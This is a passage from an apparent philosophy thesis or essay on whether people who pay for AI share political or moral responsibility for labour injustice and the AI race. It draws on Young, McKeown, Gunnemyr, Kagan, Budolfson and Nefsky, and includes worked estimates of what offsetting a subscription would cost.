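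Karya's example shows that companies could do better, so the injustice is avoidable. To call it deliberate, we would need evidence that companies keep conditions poor because they gain from doing so. Muldoon and colleagues offer some support, having found that a small difference in cost can move a contract from one side of the world to the other. A supplier that raises wages therefore risks losing its clients. But clients who always choose the cheapest supplier would produce this result even if they never thought about wages. On the published evidence, the injustice in data work is at least avoidable, and whether it is deliberate probably varies from company to company.

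Sharma concludes that large technology companies bear moral responsibility for both injustices and leaves the political responsibility of ordinary people mostly to future work. The thesis does suggest "AI minimisation", which means building and using large models only where a smaller, specialised one would not do. An AI buyer could apply that test before paying for the most capable model.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, come closer to classifying the race itself. They write about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. A record score brings publicity, trust and customers. Well-funded laboratories can afford the computing power to achieve one, and they increasingly create the most popular tests as well. OpenAI, for example, paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, but did not disclose this until it released o3,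 a model it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. Researchers with less money must chase the same scores or accept that few people will notice their work. Those who build systems for less widely spoken languages get little credit, because most of the popular tests for language models measure performance in English.

Branford and Kraft argue that this culture involves four of the five forms of oppression that Young described in an earlier book: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism, in which one group's standards pass for universal ones. They call the injustice avoidable, although it first looks pure because no single organisation started the competition and most researchers who take part want to measure AI well. They reason that the harms are now foreseeable and that the leading laboratories have the power to change how the field tests its models. Those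 laboratories therefore bear a greater share of the responsibility, though everyone else in the field keeps some.

The reasoning does not depend on how serious the harm is, although the word "oppression" seems strong for a researcher whose work goes unnoticed, particularly beside an annotator who cannot pay her rent. It also includes AI buyers, since a company that picks whichever model tops the rankings adds to the rewards for topping them.

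### Is the AI race avoidable or deliberate?

None of these works classifies the AI race as a whole, so applying McKeown's conditions to it is new. The race is clearly not a pure injustice, because an injustice is pure only if nobody can foresee it. AI buyers do not intend harm, and most developers presumably do not either, but developers foresee many of the risks, and some say so publicly. After years of press coverage, developers almost certainly know about the conditions in data work and mining.

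It is harder to say whether anyone has the capacity to change the race. No developer or state would end it by stopping alone. Buddeberg compares the military use of AI to the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, because each side feels compelled to acquire whatever the other might use. If capacity means the power to end the race single-handedly, perhaps nobody has it.

McKeown's own examples suggest a less demanding test. She names landlords and the government as the agents who could act on housing, even though no individual landlord can make a city affordable. Similarly, a handful of developers and a few governments could together slow the AI race or set rules for it, whereas ending climate change would require changes from almost everyone. Governments can also bind the companies in their own territory. Rivalry between states comes closest to a pure injustice because no higher authority can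 bind them, but even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. The race is therefore best classed as avoidable, though the main agents would have to act together.

Calling the injustice deliberate would go too far. Developers race on purpose and profit from racing, but McKeown's category requires that they keep the injustice itself going because they benefit from it. A clothing company, for example, gains directly from low wages. A developer whose product replaces office workers gains from the replacement, but not from leaving those workers without an income afterwards. It also wouldn't gain from an accident that better testing could have prevented.

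Some acts within the race could still be deliberate. A developer that lobbied against a common safety rule to protect its lead, or dropped a supplier for raising annotators' pay, would be knowingly prolonging a danger for its own benefit. The same company might deserve severe blame for such acts and much milder blame for failing to slow down when its rivals would not.

This classification moves most of the blame from AI buyers to developers and governments. Buyers still have a political responsibility, and because the race is avoidable, they know which companies and governments to press. If it were a pure injustice, they could only work towards a different economic system.

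McKeown's account of power also gives buyers a reason not to consider themselves bystanders. She counts consumers among the groups whose cooperation keeps clothing companies powerful, and AI buyers support developers in the same way. A student with a subscription is an ordinary participant, but some buyers have more power. A government can regulate AI as well as buy it, and a company that spends more than $10 million a year with one developer can expect that developer to listen to its concerns. If such buyers could improve matters and do nothing, McKeown's argument for blaming powerful agents may apply to them too.

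### Could a fast race be just?

Someone might accept all these facts and deny that the race is unjust. Buddeberg concedes that AI does not always lead to structural injustice, and she mentions hopes that it will relieve staff shortages and help to limit climate change. If cheap medical advice and teaching most help people who now have neither, then delaying progress would harm the worse-off. Some theories of justice would support this defence. John Rawls, for example, held that inequalities can be just if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. On that view, the developers' enormous gains would not be unjust in themselves.

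This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rapid AI progress is unjust as such. It is a weaker reply to the complaints of particular groups, because the benefits of AI do not depend on treating those groups badly. The Kenyan worker whose payslip Muldoon and colleagues checked earned about $28 a month less than Sama's living wage. Sama has at most about 4,000 employees at its East African centres. If all of them were underpaid by the same amount, closing the gap would cost about $1.3 million a year, which is less than OpenAI and Anthropic together take in every ten minutes. Other suppliers employ many more people, and some pay worse, but paying fair wages would hardly slow AI progress.

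The defence also needs more than a large total benefit. The gain to a patient whose cancer a model detects early does not compensate a moderator whom the work has traumatised, because they are different people. To satisfy Rawls's principle, the worst-off would have to do better under the present race than under any workable alternative, including a slower or better-regulated one.

Evidence could settle much of this. Researchers could compare the health and incomes of poor households in places that get AI services early with those in similar places that get them later. That would show whether AI helps the worse-off, but not whether the race to develop it does. To judge the race, they would need to estimate how much sooner competition delivers the benefits than a regulated pace would, and how many harms come from haste. They would also have to follow the people the industry harms, such as annotators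 and workers whom AI replaces, long enough to see whether they find better work. Sama presents its jobs as a step toward better ones, but when researchers visited in 2023, it had not surveyed its former employees for some time.

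## Does buying AI make someone responsible for what the industry does?

A customer can believe that the AI industry treats data workers unjustly and that the AI race is unjust too, and still ask why she should be responsible for changing either. Young would answer that the customer is responsible because she takes part in the processes that produce these injustices. The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr disagrees in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), arguing that people can be responsible for changing an injustice they have no part in, and that some who do take part have no such responsibility.

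### Limiting and Allocative

Gunnemyr divides Young's model into two principles. Under the Limiting principle, a person shares the responsibility to challenge an unjust process if and only if she participates in it. Under the Allocative principle, what she should do depends roughly on the power, privilege, interest and collective ability that her position in the process gives her. In *Responsibility*, McKeown (2022) gives examples from the clothing trade. A middle-class shopper can more easily afford ethically made clothes than a working-class one, and a student can press her university to buy Fair Trade clothing. A student who pays for AI could likewise ask her university how it chooses the AI it licenses.

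Nussbaum thought Young also required that a person be in a position to take on the responsibility. On that reading, Young had already excused people who cannot act. Gunnemyr points to passages that count against this reading, including one in which Young says that no participant is exempt.

### Can outsiders be responsible?

Some brothels in Thailand buy teenage girls from their parents and hold them until they have worked off the price. Gunnemyr takes this case from McKeown and adds people who have nothing to do with the trade but could, with little sacrifice, help reduce demand and raise the families' incomes. It seems obvious that they should help. Under Limiting, however, only participants such as the brothel owners and their customers are responsible, and they are the people least likely to act.

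He also mentions activists who campaign against fur farming and neither buy nor wear fur. Under Limiting, they have no responsibility to protest, though they believe they do. His most artificial case is a self-sufficient community of scientists who have lived off the grid for years. They develop something that would greatly improve conditions in the clothing trade, and since they could share it without much trouble, surely they should.

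Young could reply that outsiders still have duties, but not duties of justice. She accepted that people owe one another basic respect simply as human beings, and she thought justice demands more than that. This reply is consistent but makes little practical difference, since the scientists would have to do the same thing for the same workers whatever we called their duty. A defender of Young might also say that the fur activists do participate, because they vote in and pay taxes to a state that permits fur farms. But that definition is so broad that almost everyone would count as participating in almost everything.

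In work that Gunnemyr quotes, McKeown calls political responsibility limitless because the global economy connects everyone. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, she explains that people are connected because they reproduce social structures through their habits and attitudes as well as their purchases. Gunnemyr restates her position as a broader version of Limiting, under which a person is responsible for an unjust process if they participate in a larger process that contains it. He doubts that buying bread at the local supermarket can make anyone responsible for Thai brothels. The broader principle also still leaves out the off-grid scientists, who are not part of the global economy. He acknowledges that McKeown allows for kinds of connection other than participation in that economy, so his examples refute the principle but not her whole view.

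The broad reading also makes AI buyers responsible for reasons that have almost nothing to do with buying. McKeown describes the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea of infinite responsibility for other people as "utterly overwhelming", and her own view is almost as broad. She keeps it manageable by leaving people a good deal of discretion. When The Irish Times (2024) asked her what the average citizen's responsibility is, she said that people need room to decide that for themselves. But if everyone is connected to every injustice, subscribing to an AI product gives someone no particular reason to work on injustice in AI rather than in housing or sweatshops.

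Gunnemyr's other argument against Limiting concerns capacity. All four considerations in Allocative bear on what a person can do, even interest, because the people who suffer from a process usually know most about how to change it. He finds it odd that capacity should be the main factor in deciding what people ought to do but irrelevant to whether they are responsible.

It is less odd than he suggests, because income tax has a similar structure. Living in a country generally makes a person liable to its tax, and her income then determines how much she pays. Nobody infers that rich foreigners owe tax there too. But the tax system works because the state can make residents pay, whereas nobody can make brothel owners reform their trade. When participants will not act, there is a strong case for turning to whoever can act.

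Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, tries to combine capacity and participation. She argues that unjust structures shape the agents within them, and that this shaping makes the agents responsible because it gives them the power to transform the structures. Her argument fits some AI buyers well. A company that spends millions of dollars a year with a developer has influence over it because it is a customer. The argument does not fit the scientists, whose power to help comes from outside the structure.

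### Is taking part enough?

Limiting also implies that every participant is responsible. Gunnemyr's counterexamples include a single parent with several badly paid jobs and a garment worker who would risk harassment, unemployment and poverty by joining a union. Young's model lets people decide how to act, and Gunnemyr adds that it could also let them decide when. But some people will never have a reasonable chance to act.

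Gunnemyr thinks the principle needs two revisions. McKeown would excuse people who are unable to act on their responsibility, which seems right for a girl locked in a brothel. That excuse does not fit a worker who could safely join a union but might then earn too little to feed her children. She has a reason to join, but her duty to her family outweighs it. Gunnemyr therefore proposes treating political responsibility as a pro tanto obligation, meaning a weighty reason that other reasons can defeat. On the revised principle, participants have this obligation unless they lack a reasonable opportunity to act on it.

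A freelance translator who has lost half her clients to AI, and now pays for it herself to keep the others, participates in the process that is harming her. Needing to pay her rent excuses her for buying AI, but not for failing to do what Young mainly asks of participants, which is to join with others in changing the process. She could do that through her professional association without cancelling her subscription. An excuse for not acting would have to concern the time, money or risk that political action involves, and most subscribers in rich countries could at least write to a politician.

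This half of Gunnemyr's critique weakens Young's model less than his examples of outsiders do. She had already conceded that nobody can work on every injustice they contribute to, and his revisions keep most of the model.

### What consumers owe on a wider liability model

Barry and Macdonald make a different criticism in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* They distinguish three aspects of a responsibility. Its ground is the reason for assigning it to a particular person. Its stringency is how hard it is to set aside by appealing to the burden on oneself or the greater good. Its demandingness is how much it requires. A responsibility can be stringent but require very little, like a promise to return a borrowed pen.

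Barry and Macdonald mainly dispute Young's ground for responsibility. They would keep liability and extend it. On their account, a consumer is responsible for a labour injustice if her conduct contributes causally to it, she could reasonably have foreseen this, and she could have avoided it without great sacrifice. She need not have intended any harm, and she may have acted wrongly without deserving blame. What she could have foreseen includes what she could have found out with reasonable effort, a point they borrow from the legal idea of due diligence. When clothing brands argued in their defence that they knew too little about their suppliers, campaigners told them to invest in finding out.

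On Barry and Macdonald's account, two shoppers who buy the same shirt can have different responsibilities, though Young would count both as participants. Barry and Macdonald would hold a well-off shopper responsible if she had read about the factory and could easily have bought another shirt, but probably not a shopper who had no affordable alternative. Their approach sets clearer limits on responsibility than Young's and gives people less excuse for ignoring a responsibility that applies to them.

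They also argue that Young's model shares the difficulty she found in liability, because working out who participates in a transnational process is about as hard as working out who causes its results. Her idea of privilege is also ambiguous. Sweatshop conditions tend to be worst in factories that supply cheap shops, so poor customers may gain most from those conditions, while rich customers can most easily change what they buy. AI presents a comparable ambiguity. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter, so people on free or cheap plans may get far more than they pay for, while the large companies that pay the most have more choice.

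Barry and Macdonald mention a proposal by the legal theorist Gunther Teubner that when nobody can trace a harm to one member of a network, each member should pay according to its share in the network. An AI customer who pays $240 a year provides about one part in 450 million of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at its third-quarter rate. If customers had to cover a $1 billion harm in proportion to their spending, she would owe about $2.20, and a company that spent $10 million would owe about $93,000. That could be a fair way to raise compensation, but paying her share would do nothing to change the industry.

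Barry and Macdonald accept that liability is not yet enough, because institutions that trace and assign it across borders develop slowly. They think the solidarity Young called for may be useful in the meantime. No such institutions exist for AI customers, so for now Young's model is more useful there than in an industry where the law can already assign liability.

### Four people and five grounds

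Gunnemyr thinks participation only seems to create responsibility because participants usually meet at least one of five other conditions: they help to cause the injustice, are morally responsible for it, benefit from it, have communal ties with those who suffer, or can change things without unreasonable difficulty. Moral responsibility here depends on someone's conduct, for instance whether she foresaw the harm or was negligent. Gunnemyr does not discuss AI, so the following table extends his list to a new case.

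| | Paying subscriber | Free user | Customer of a bank that uses AI without asking her | Campaigner who has never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participates, as Young requires | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Hardly, if at all |
| Helps to cause the injustice | With money and perhaps data | With attention and perhaps data | Very slightly, through the bank | Perhaps through what she has posted online |
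| Is morally responsible | Only if the harm was foreseeable and easy to avoid | Only if the harm was foreseeable and easy to avoid | No | No |
| Benefits | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Little |
| Has communal ties with those harmed | Loose | Loose | Very loose | Depends on her own links |
| Has the capacity to help | Some, with others | Some, with others | Some, by questioning the bank | Often the most |

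The subscriber meets several of the conditions. Her payment, whatever its individual effect, is part of the revenue that developers and investors rely on, and competition gives her a better product sooner. Whether she is morally responsible depends on her circumstances. Years of press coverage have made it easy to find out how data workers are treated, but giving up AI would be much harder for a programmer than for someone who uses it to plan holidays.

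Free users can share responsibility too, since Young's test is whether people contribute by their actions. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services as they apply to consumers in the European Union, and criticised the default use of people's data for training. A free user who has never changed that setting may be helping to build the next model. Mühlhoff (2025) goes further in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, arguing that the shared habits of everyone who uses digital media make most AI possible. If so, even the campaigner has probably contributed. But when she posted a recipe in 2012, she could hardly have foreseen that a developer would train a model on it, so her contribution gives her little or no responsibility on Barry and Macdonald's account.

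The bank's customer is the hardest case. Her fees help pay for the bank's AI, but she did not choose it and may not know about it. Gunnemyr asks a similar question about a public employee whose salary comes partly from taxes on the clothing trade, and notes that Young never explained where participation stops. The bank's AI might give the customer quicker service or wrongly refuse her a loan. She can help in a modest way by asking the bank what AI it uses and how to appeal a decision. Her responsibility as a customer seems to go little further than that.

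The campaigner gives the clearest support for Gunnemyr's view. She may know legislators and journalists and have years of organising experience. Under Limiting, she is the only one of the four who plausibly has no responsibility, yet she would become responsible if she opened a free account to check a fact. It makes much more sense to say that she was already responsible because of what she can do.

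Capacity also has a drawback as a ground for responsibility, because someone who can campaign about AI can also campaign about prisons or malaria. Young rejected the idea that we have identical duties to all human beings partly because it demands too much. Gunnemyr limits the demand to what people can do without unreasonable burden, but he does not rank his five grounds. Moellendorf's *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology* (2021) suggests how they might combine. Anyone who passes a drowning child should rescue her, but the person who pushed her in has a special duty as well. By analogy, everyone who can help improve the AI industry has some reason to do so, and AI buyers have an additional reason that is harder to set aside. In Barry and Macdonald's terms, buying makes the responsibility more stringent, and greater capacity makes it more demanding.

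Some critics object to holding users responsible for AI's harms. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* cites calls for people to be less polite to chatbots to save energy. The article calls reliance on such personal virtue especially problematic because chatbots suggest follow-up questions that encourage more use, and it asks for structural solutions instead. This criticism is persuasive against advice about private habits, but less so against Young and McKeown, who want individuals to press governments and companies for such solutions.

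### Does cancelling end the responsibility?

Young did not settle whether people remain responsible after they stop taking part. Gunnemyr asks whether a shareholder stops being responsible when she sells her shares, and whether a person could escape all political responsibility by moving to the forest and cutting ties with civilisation. He leaves both questions open.

Under Limiting, a subscriber who really stopped participating would be free of the responsibility from that day. Young said that one shopper who refused to buy suspect clothes would not change the workers' conditions, so cancelling alone does not fulfil the responsibility. It would be strange if cancelling could end a responsibility that it does so little to fulfil.

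Few people who cancel would leave completely, since they may keep the free version, work for an employer that licenses AI, or move to a competitor. On McKeown's broader view, hardly anyone could leave, although she remarks that Young's model would be unnecessary if people still lived in self-sufficient communities with little effect on the environment.

Most of Gunnemyr's grounds for responsibility would still apply even if a subscriber cancelled completely. The developer has already spent her past payments and will not untrain the models they helped to fund. Barry and Macdonald distinguish reasons that come from past contributions from reasons to stop contributing now, and cancelling addresses only the latter. How much her past payments count depends on what she could have known when she made them. She also keeps what she gained. A designer who used AI to double her business, for example,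 still has the clients after she cancels. Moellendorf would compare her to someone who innocently buys stolen art. She has done nothing wrong, but she may still owe something. Cancelling also hardly changes her capacity to help, because she can still vote even though she loses her leverage as a customer.

A customer's reason for cancelling also matters. Moellendorf's proposed definition of contributing to an injustice makes an exception for people who act to change the rules, such as workers on strike. He thinks it would be absurd if a boycott made the boycotters responsible for the injustice they oppose, and he regards boycotting as an appropriate way for consumers to act on a responsibility they already have. Intention cannot be the whole test, since a researcher who subscribes to expose a model's faults still pays the developer. But it does distinguish a customer who cancels to save $20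 a month from one who tells the company why she is leaving and persuades others to join her. Only the second has begun to do what Young asked. If the first does nothing more, she has less reason to act than someone who still subscribes, but more than an equally capable person who never paid for AI.

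## Does it matter that one purchase changes almost nothing?

A student may accept that she shares responsibility for the AI industry and still see no point in cancelling her subscription. OpenAI and Anthropic will presumably train the same models with or without her $20 a month. According to what philosophers call the inefficacy objection, a person has no duty to stop buying if one purchase makes no difference to the harm. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) describes a stronger version, on which the harm does not even give her a reason to stop.

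The objection claims that one purchase makes no difference, and that an act is pointless if it makes no difference. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disputes the first claim, which Mark Budolfson largely defends, and Julia Nefsky disputes the second.

### A small chance of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most of his customers have no effect on how many birds a farm raises. But a customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. If the butcher ordered 1,000 at a time, the chance would fall to 1 in 1,000 but the order would grow to 1,000, so the expected effect would be the same.

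Whether one purchase changes the butcher's order depends on the day's total. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them had not. If 67 do, no single purchase changes the order, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. The odds of changing the order stay the same as long as the customer has no idea what the total will be.

An AI developer might behave like the butcher. Suppose it commits another $1 billion to computing power each time its annual revenue rises by $1 billion. A subscriber who pays $240 a year then has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of triggering another $1 billion commitment, so her expected contribution is $240 of computing power.

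Kagan's argument counts against a purchase only if all such purchases together do more harm than good. If *n* people buy, and their purchases do total harm *H* and total good *G*, each purchase has an expected value of (*G* − *H*)/*n*. Kagan assumes that factory-farmed chicken does more harm than good, but people disagree about whether AI does. Someone who expects AI's medical and educational benefits to outweigh its dangers can accept the argument and still pay for AI.

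### What absorbs a small purchase

Kagan allows an exception for customers with special information. If a reliable informant told you that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today, you could buy the 67th without affecting any bird. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues that this exception applies in much of ordinary life, because we usually know enough about a market to tell that one purchase is far from a tipping point.

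Budolfson gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra shirt, the chance that Richard sells exactly 18,001 would have to be 1 in 5,000. Given his sales record, it is far lower. Budolfson thinks the meat trade has similar but smaller buffers. Shops and wholesalers reliably have some meat left over, and ranchers base the number of cattle they raise mainly on their land, budget and the price of feed.

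AI has no unsold stock, and many AI buyers pay the developer directly, so a $20 payment raises the developer's revenue by $20. This matters for complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit. Budolfson doubts that people who eat chicken are complicit in factory farming, because he thinks one person's purchases do not change the farms' revenue. That reason does not apply to people who pay an AI developer directly.

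In AI, the buffers lie between a developer's revenue and its decisions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing power to serve its customers, leaving most of it for other purposes. But a company with more than $100 billion in reserve does not change its training plans for $20, and investors cannot detect one subscriber's $60 in quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The payment is not wasted, because the developer can spend next year what it does not need now. It is much more doubtful that the payment attracts more money from investors.

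### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, accepts that some acts have no realistic chance of changing the outcome, but she denies that this makes them useless. Someone who votes in a national election often thinks of her vote as a small step towards her candidate's victory, and she can do so without imagining that it will decide the result.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions under which an act can help in Nefsky's sense. When the person acts, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to occur partly because too few people act as she does, and also possible that it will occur partly because enough of them do. Suppose passengers are bailing out a leaking ship with buckets, and nobody knows whether they will be fast enough. Each bucketful can help, even if one more or less would not determine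 whether the ship sinks. But if automatic pumps are certain to start in time, the bailing is superfluous, although it may still be part of what keeps the ship afloat.

An AI buyer might refuse to pay in order to slow the AI race. A lasting fall in demand across the whole market is possible and would probably slow the race, so a person who cancels can help to slow it. If governments were certain to replace every lost dollar, cancelling would be superfluous.

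These conditions are easy to meet. They require only that a mass refusal be possible, so they do not show how strong a reason the student has. Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by Nefsky's own standards because, in some of the cases it is meant to cover, the reason it supplies is too weak to outweigh a minor convenience. Katz's account has a similar problem. Katz argues that a purchase contributes causally to a wrong even when the wrong would have happened anyway, which can make the buyer complicit. But Katz acknowledges that this leaves open why the buyer should avoid complicity when her contribution is so small.

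Nefsky's account of obligation in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* is more useful to AI buyers. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally takes an old car to the woods to go hiking. One of Lavish's trips may produce the same emissions and pleasure as one of Green's. If each trip is judged by its expected effects, then both are wrong or neither is, though Lavish's way of life seems wrong and Green's does not. Nefsky concludes that the obligation is imperfect, meaning that people must refrain often enough over time, but no particular trip need be wrong.

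By the same reasoning, a designer who pays for the best model for a month to finish a difficult job isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, but a company that runs every routine email through it might be. Young expressed a similar idea when she once counted discretion among the features of political responsibility.

### What would it cost to offset a subscription?

If a subscription does a little expected harm, perhaps the subscriber can pay to offset it. In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, Dickens (2025) tries to work out how much a subscriber would have to give to AI safety charities to do so. Michael Dickens posted it on October 4, 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He assumes that AI companies will eventually build a system far more intelligent than people, that it may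 well kill everyone, and that each subscription brings this slightly closer.

Dickens's model first estimates how much a dollar of revenue adds to a developer's valuation. A higher valuation lets the developer raise more capital, which it spends. Dickens divides this extra spending by AI companies' total annual spending, then multiplies the result by the cost of offsetting all the harm those companies do.

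He estimates that each dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a company's valuation, based on the typical ratio for a start-up in 2025, and assumes that companies raise 5% to 20% of their valuation as capital. He expects AI companies to spend $66 billion in 2026. He supposes that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much, or $300 million to $10 billion, would be enough to offset the companies' harm.

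The table below repeats the calculation with three sets of inputs. The low case uses $1, which reflects the view that current revenue hardly affects a valuation. The high case uses $36, from Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. The middle case uses the midpoints of Dickens's other ranges.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation added by $1 of revenue | $1 | $7 | $36 |
| Share of valuation raised as capital | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
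| Yearly spending by AI companies | $66 billion | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Cost of offsetting all their harm | $0.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Donation per $1 of subscription | $0.0002 | $0.05 | $1.09 |
| Donation per $240 yearly subscription | $0.05 | $11 | $262 |

In the middle case, a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the company's valuation and lets it raise and spend another 87.5 cents. That is a tiny share of $66 billion, but the same share of $3.6 billion is about 5 cents, close to Dickens's own median of 6 cents.

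His mean is much higher, at 87 cents, because the uncertain inputs are multiplied together. A few high values can produce a very large result, while low values can only bring it down towards zero. Even the three results in the table average 38 cents, about eight times the middle one. Dickens used Squiggle, a programming language that draws inputs at random based on the ranges a user gives it. It usually treats a range as covering only 90% of the possibilities, so some inputs can fall outside it. Half of his results were 6 cents or less, so the other half must have averaged at least $1.68, more than the highest figure in the table. Someone who wants to cancel out the expected harm should use the mean, but it depends on extreme combinations of inputs, for which there is the least evidence.

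Some of the inputs are already out of date. Dickens based the $66 billion on the money that three developers raised in 2025, although the figures he lists give $84 billion. In 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's third-quarter results imply that the two companies alone have costs of about $154 billion a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the middle result from 5 cents to 2. The multiple of 36 had fallen to about 22 by November. Dickens's range for the share raised as capital is less dated, since Anthropic's November sale brought in a little over 5% of its valuation, at the bottom of that range.

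A larger industry may also do more harm and cost more to offset, so the true price may not have fallen. Dickens admits that he has "no clue" what offsetting the harm would cost. His model divides that cost evenly over every dollar the companies spend. Like Kagan, he assumes that one more dollar has the average effect. If Budolfson is right about buffers, the proper figure for one subscriber is lower.

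Other forum users have arrived at very different amounts. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* describes a pledge to match $480 of subscription fees over two years with $480 in donations to two organisations that work on AI risk. The one-to-one ratio was used only because it was easy for others to copy. In a discussion started by Jacob Watts, a commenter said that $10 a year would more than make up for a $20 monthly subscription. The commenter suggested assuming that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels out the same percentage increase in capabilities spending. Applied to Dickens's figures, that rule gives between 11 and 36 cents a year. These methods all look reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of several hundred, so a subscriber can't use any of them to work out what she owes.

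Some forum users think that paying does no harm because developers are not short of funds. They argue that OpenAI could sell more shares if it needed another billion dollars, so a subscription only means that existing shareholders give up slightly less of the company. One comment on *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* adds that a steady income from customers might make a developer less reckless than relying on venture capital would. People who refuse to pay answer that purchases are the only leverage a consumer has. In *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?*, one of them accepts a minor loss of convenience to avoid rewarding companies for "highly unsafe race dynamics".

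The argument about funds gives good reason to doubt that one subscription matters, but it does not show that subscriptions in general are harmless, since investors buy the shares because they expect customers to pay. The argument about leverage is wrong as it stands, because a customer can also vote, question her employer's choice of software or join a campaign, and any of these may do more than withholding $20.

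Offsetting also has a moral limit. Dickens is unsure whether it is acceptable to do harm and then pay to counteract it, though he decided to donate $240 a year to offset his own subscription. Even a donation that reduced the risk of catastrophe would not help an underpaid data annotator. But a donor who funds an organisation that campaigns for common safety rules joins other people in trying to change the process, which is closer to what Young asked for than a private cancellation.

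### Is a university too small to matter?

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, Karl de Fine Licht (2025) of Chalmers University of Technology applies the inefficacy objection to a much larger customer by asking whether a single university has strong moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. He considers environmental damage, the exploitation of data workers and the risk to students' privacy, and concludes that none of them justifies such a policy.

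Part of his argument is that a ban at one university would not prevent any training, because developers train general-purpose models for everybody. By an estimate he cites, training GPT-4 took as much energy as 2,000 American households use in a year, and the country has about 145 million homes. He also thinks developers would keep treating data workers the same way whatever one university did. A university might influence others if it were famous, but most are not.

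He then considers the view that taking part in a wrong is bad regardless of its effects. He replies that AI does not require exploitation, since developers could treat their workers decently, and that a university can press them to do so while using their products. He also thinks this view would rule out too much. Computers contain minerals from mines that exploit workers and ruin land, so a university that consistently refused to take part in such wrongs would have to give up computers.

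De Fine Licht makes a good case against bans. He points out that under a ban, students might use AI in secret, and that the poorest students would be the most likely to do so and the least able to afford tools that protect their data. He is less convincing on whether universities have strong reasons to limit what they buy. He largely discounts the energy used in training because the models already exist, but this year's payments help fund next year's models. He also does not discuss the AI race or the risk of a catastrophe, where the danger comes mainly from models that developers have not built yet.

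His argument about computers also fails if other reasons can outweigh the reason not to take part. A university may have a strong reason to avoid minerals from abusive mines and a stronger one to keep teaching. It would then use its computers for longer and question its suppliers about the mines, and that result is not absurd. Milwaukee's council did much the same when it set labour conditions for the clothing it bought.

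De Fine Licht also recommends that universities provide licensed AI tools that protect students' privacy. A university that had only tolerated students' use of free chatbots would become an AI buyer by following this recommendation. His arguments mostly concern whether to allow AI, which is a separate decision from how much to pay for it.

He concedes that universities acting together might put real pressure on AI companies, which value them as customers and recruit their graduates. He suggests that universities' position may give them stricter responsibilities than other institutions have. So although he rejects most of the arguments for restricting AI, his conclusion is close to Young's.

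### A subscription and a $50 million contract

Some customers spend far more than a single subscriber. If OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, a $240 yearly subscription is less than one part in 400 million of their revenue. A $50 million yearly contract, which a very large company or a government might sign, is one part in 2,000, equal to about 208,000 subscriptions. At Dickens's median, the subscriber would owe about $14 a year and the large customer about $3 million. At his mean, they would owe about $209 and $43.5 million, and $43.5 million is within the range he estimates the entire AI safety community spends in a year.

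By Kagan's reasoning, the $50 million contract has about 208,000 times the expected effect of the $240 subscription. By Budolfson's reasoning, the difference could be even greater, because a buffer that absorbs the loss of $240 may not absorb the loss of $50 million. If the large customer left, the developer's sales staff would notice and might have to revise a forecast.

The contract is worth $12.5 million a quarter, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so losing it would still barely affect the company's finances. A customer of this size cannot slow a developer down just by leaving, but it can negotiate before it signs, and the developer has a reason to listen.

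### Does the objection return for someone who joins a group?

Young holds the student responsible because the student takes part in the process, however little her money changes. The inefficacy objection does not undermine that reason, but it does affect how the student should act on her responsibility. Young's answer was to make the duty one of joint action rather than individual purchasing.

But Young's answer is incomplete, because each member can still ask what difference her own joining makes. Nefsky notes that the inefficacy problem can arise for activism too, because a government's decision is unlikely to depend on one ordinary person's signature or presence at a protest.

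How much of the objection remains depends on what the person does in the group. Suppose a university committee of eleven is deciding whether to attach safety conditions to a $50 million AI contract. If the other ten members are each as likely to vote for the conditions as against them, there is about a one in four chance that they tie and the eleventh member decides. Her vote then affects as much money as 208,000 subscribers pay. Few committees are so evenly divided, and a member who knows how her colleagues will vote may be as far from a tipping point as Richard's customers, but she can try to change their minds beforehand. A person who starts a group where there was none, or takes on work that nobody else will do, is also hard to replace.

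The objection does apply almost in full to signing a petition that already has a million names. Nefsky's answer still holds as long as the number of supporters could determine whether the petition succeeds. It may give the student only a weak reason to sign, but signing takes her only a minute. If she is going to give a campaign her evenings for a year, she has good reason to choose one that is short of people.

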